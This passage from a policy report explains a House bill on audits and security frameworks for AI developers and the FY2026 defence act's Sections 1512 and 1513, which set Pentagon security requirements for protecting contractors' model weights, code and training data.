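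An auditor could try to steal the weights as a test, but the provision on annual audits doesn't require it. An audit also measures a developer against its own promises, so a developer that promised only modest security could pass and still be easy to steal from. The bill would let the Commerce Department prevent this by setting strict minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need assessments from organisations that the department licenses. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as one part of a broader draft that the two sponsors had already released. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the bill will expire with the present Congress unless it becomes law first.

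### The Pentagon's rules for its suppliers

The strongest duties already in law come from the defence act of December 2025. They apply through contracts and don't involve the AI Security Center. Section 1512 of the act covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It requires a department-wide policy that includes standards for testing and auditing AI systems, but does not provide for testing the companies that build them (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

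Section 1513 does apply to those companies. The defence secretary must develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires and require contractors to follow it. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. It applies to companies that store or host the AI as well as those that develop it, so it could bind the cloud host in the example above. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

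The rules cover systems that the department has acquired, so they may leave out a contractor's next model. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much AI development would slow, which gives companies an argument for lighter requirements.

Section 1513 could still lead to penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a developer's systems. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon is to build the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its scheme for assessing contractors' security. The top level already requires contractors to run penetration tests at least once a year. If the Pentagon put the most capable AI systems at that level, their developers would have to arrange such tests, though not necessarily with the NSA. The act required a progress update to Congress by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline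 for finishing the framework.

GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a more direct proposal in an earlier draft of the same act, a partnership between the government and companies to protect highly capable AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the final act's cyber and AI provisions lists no such partnership.
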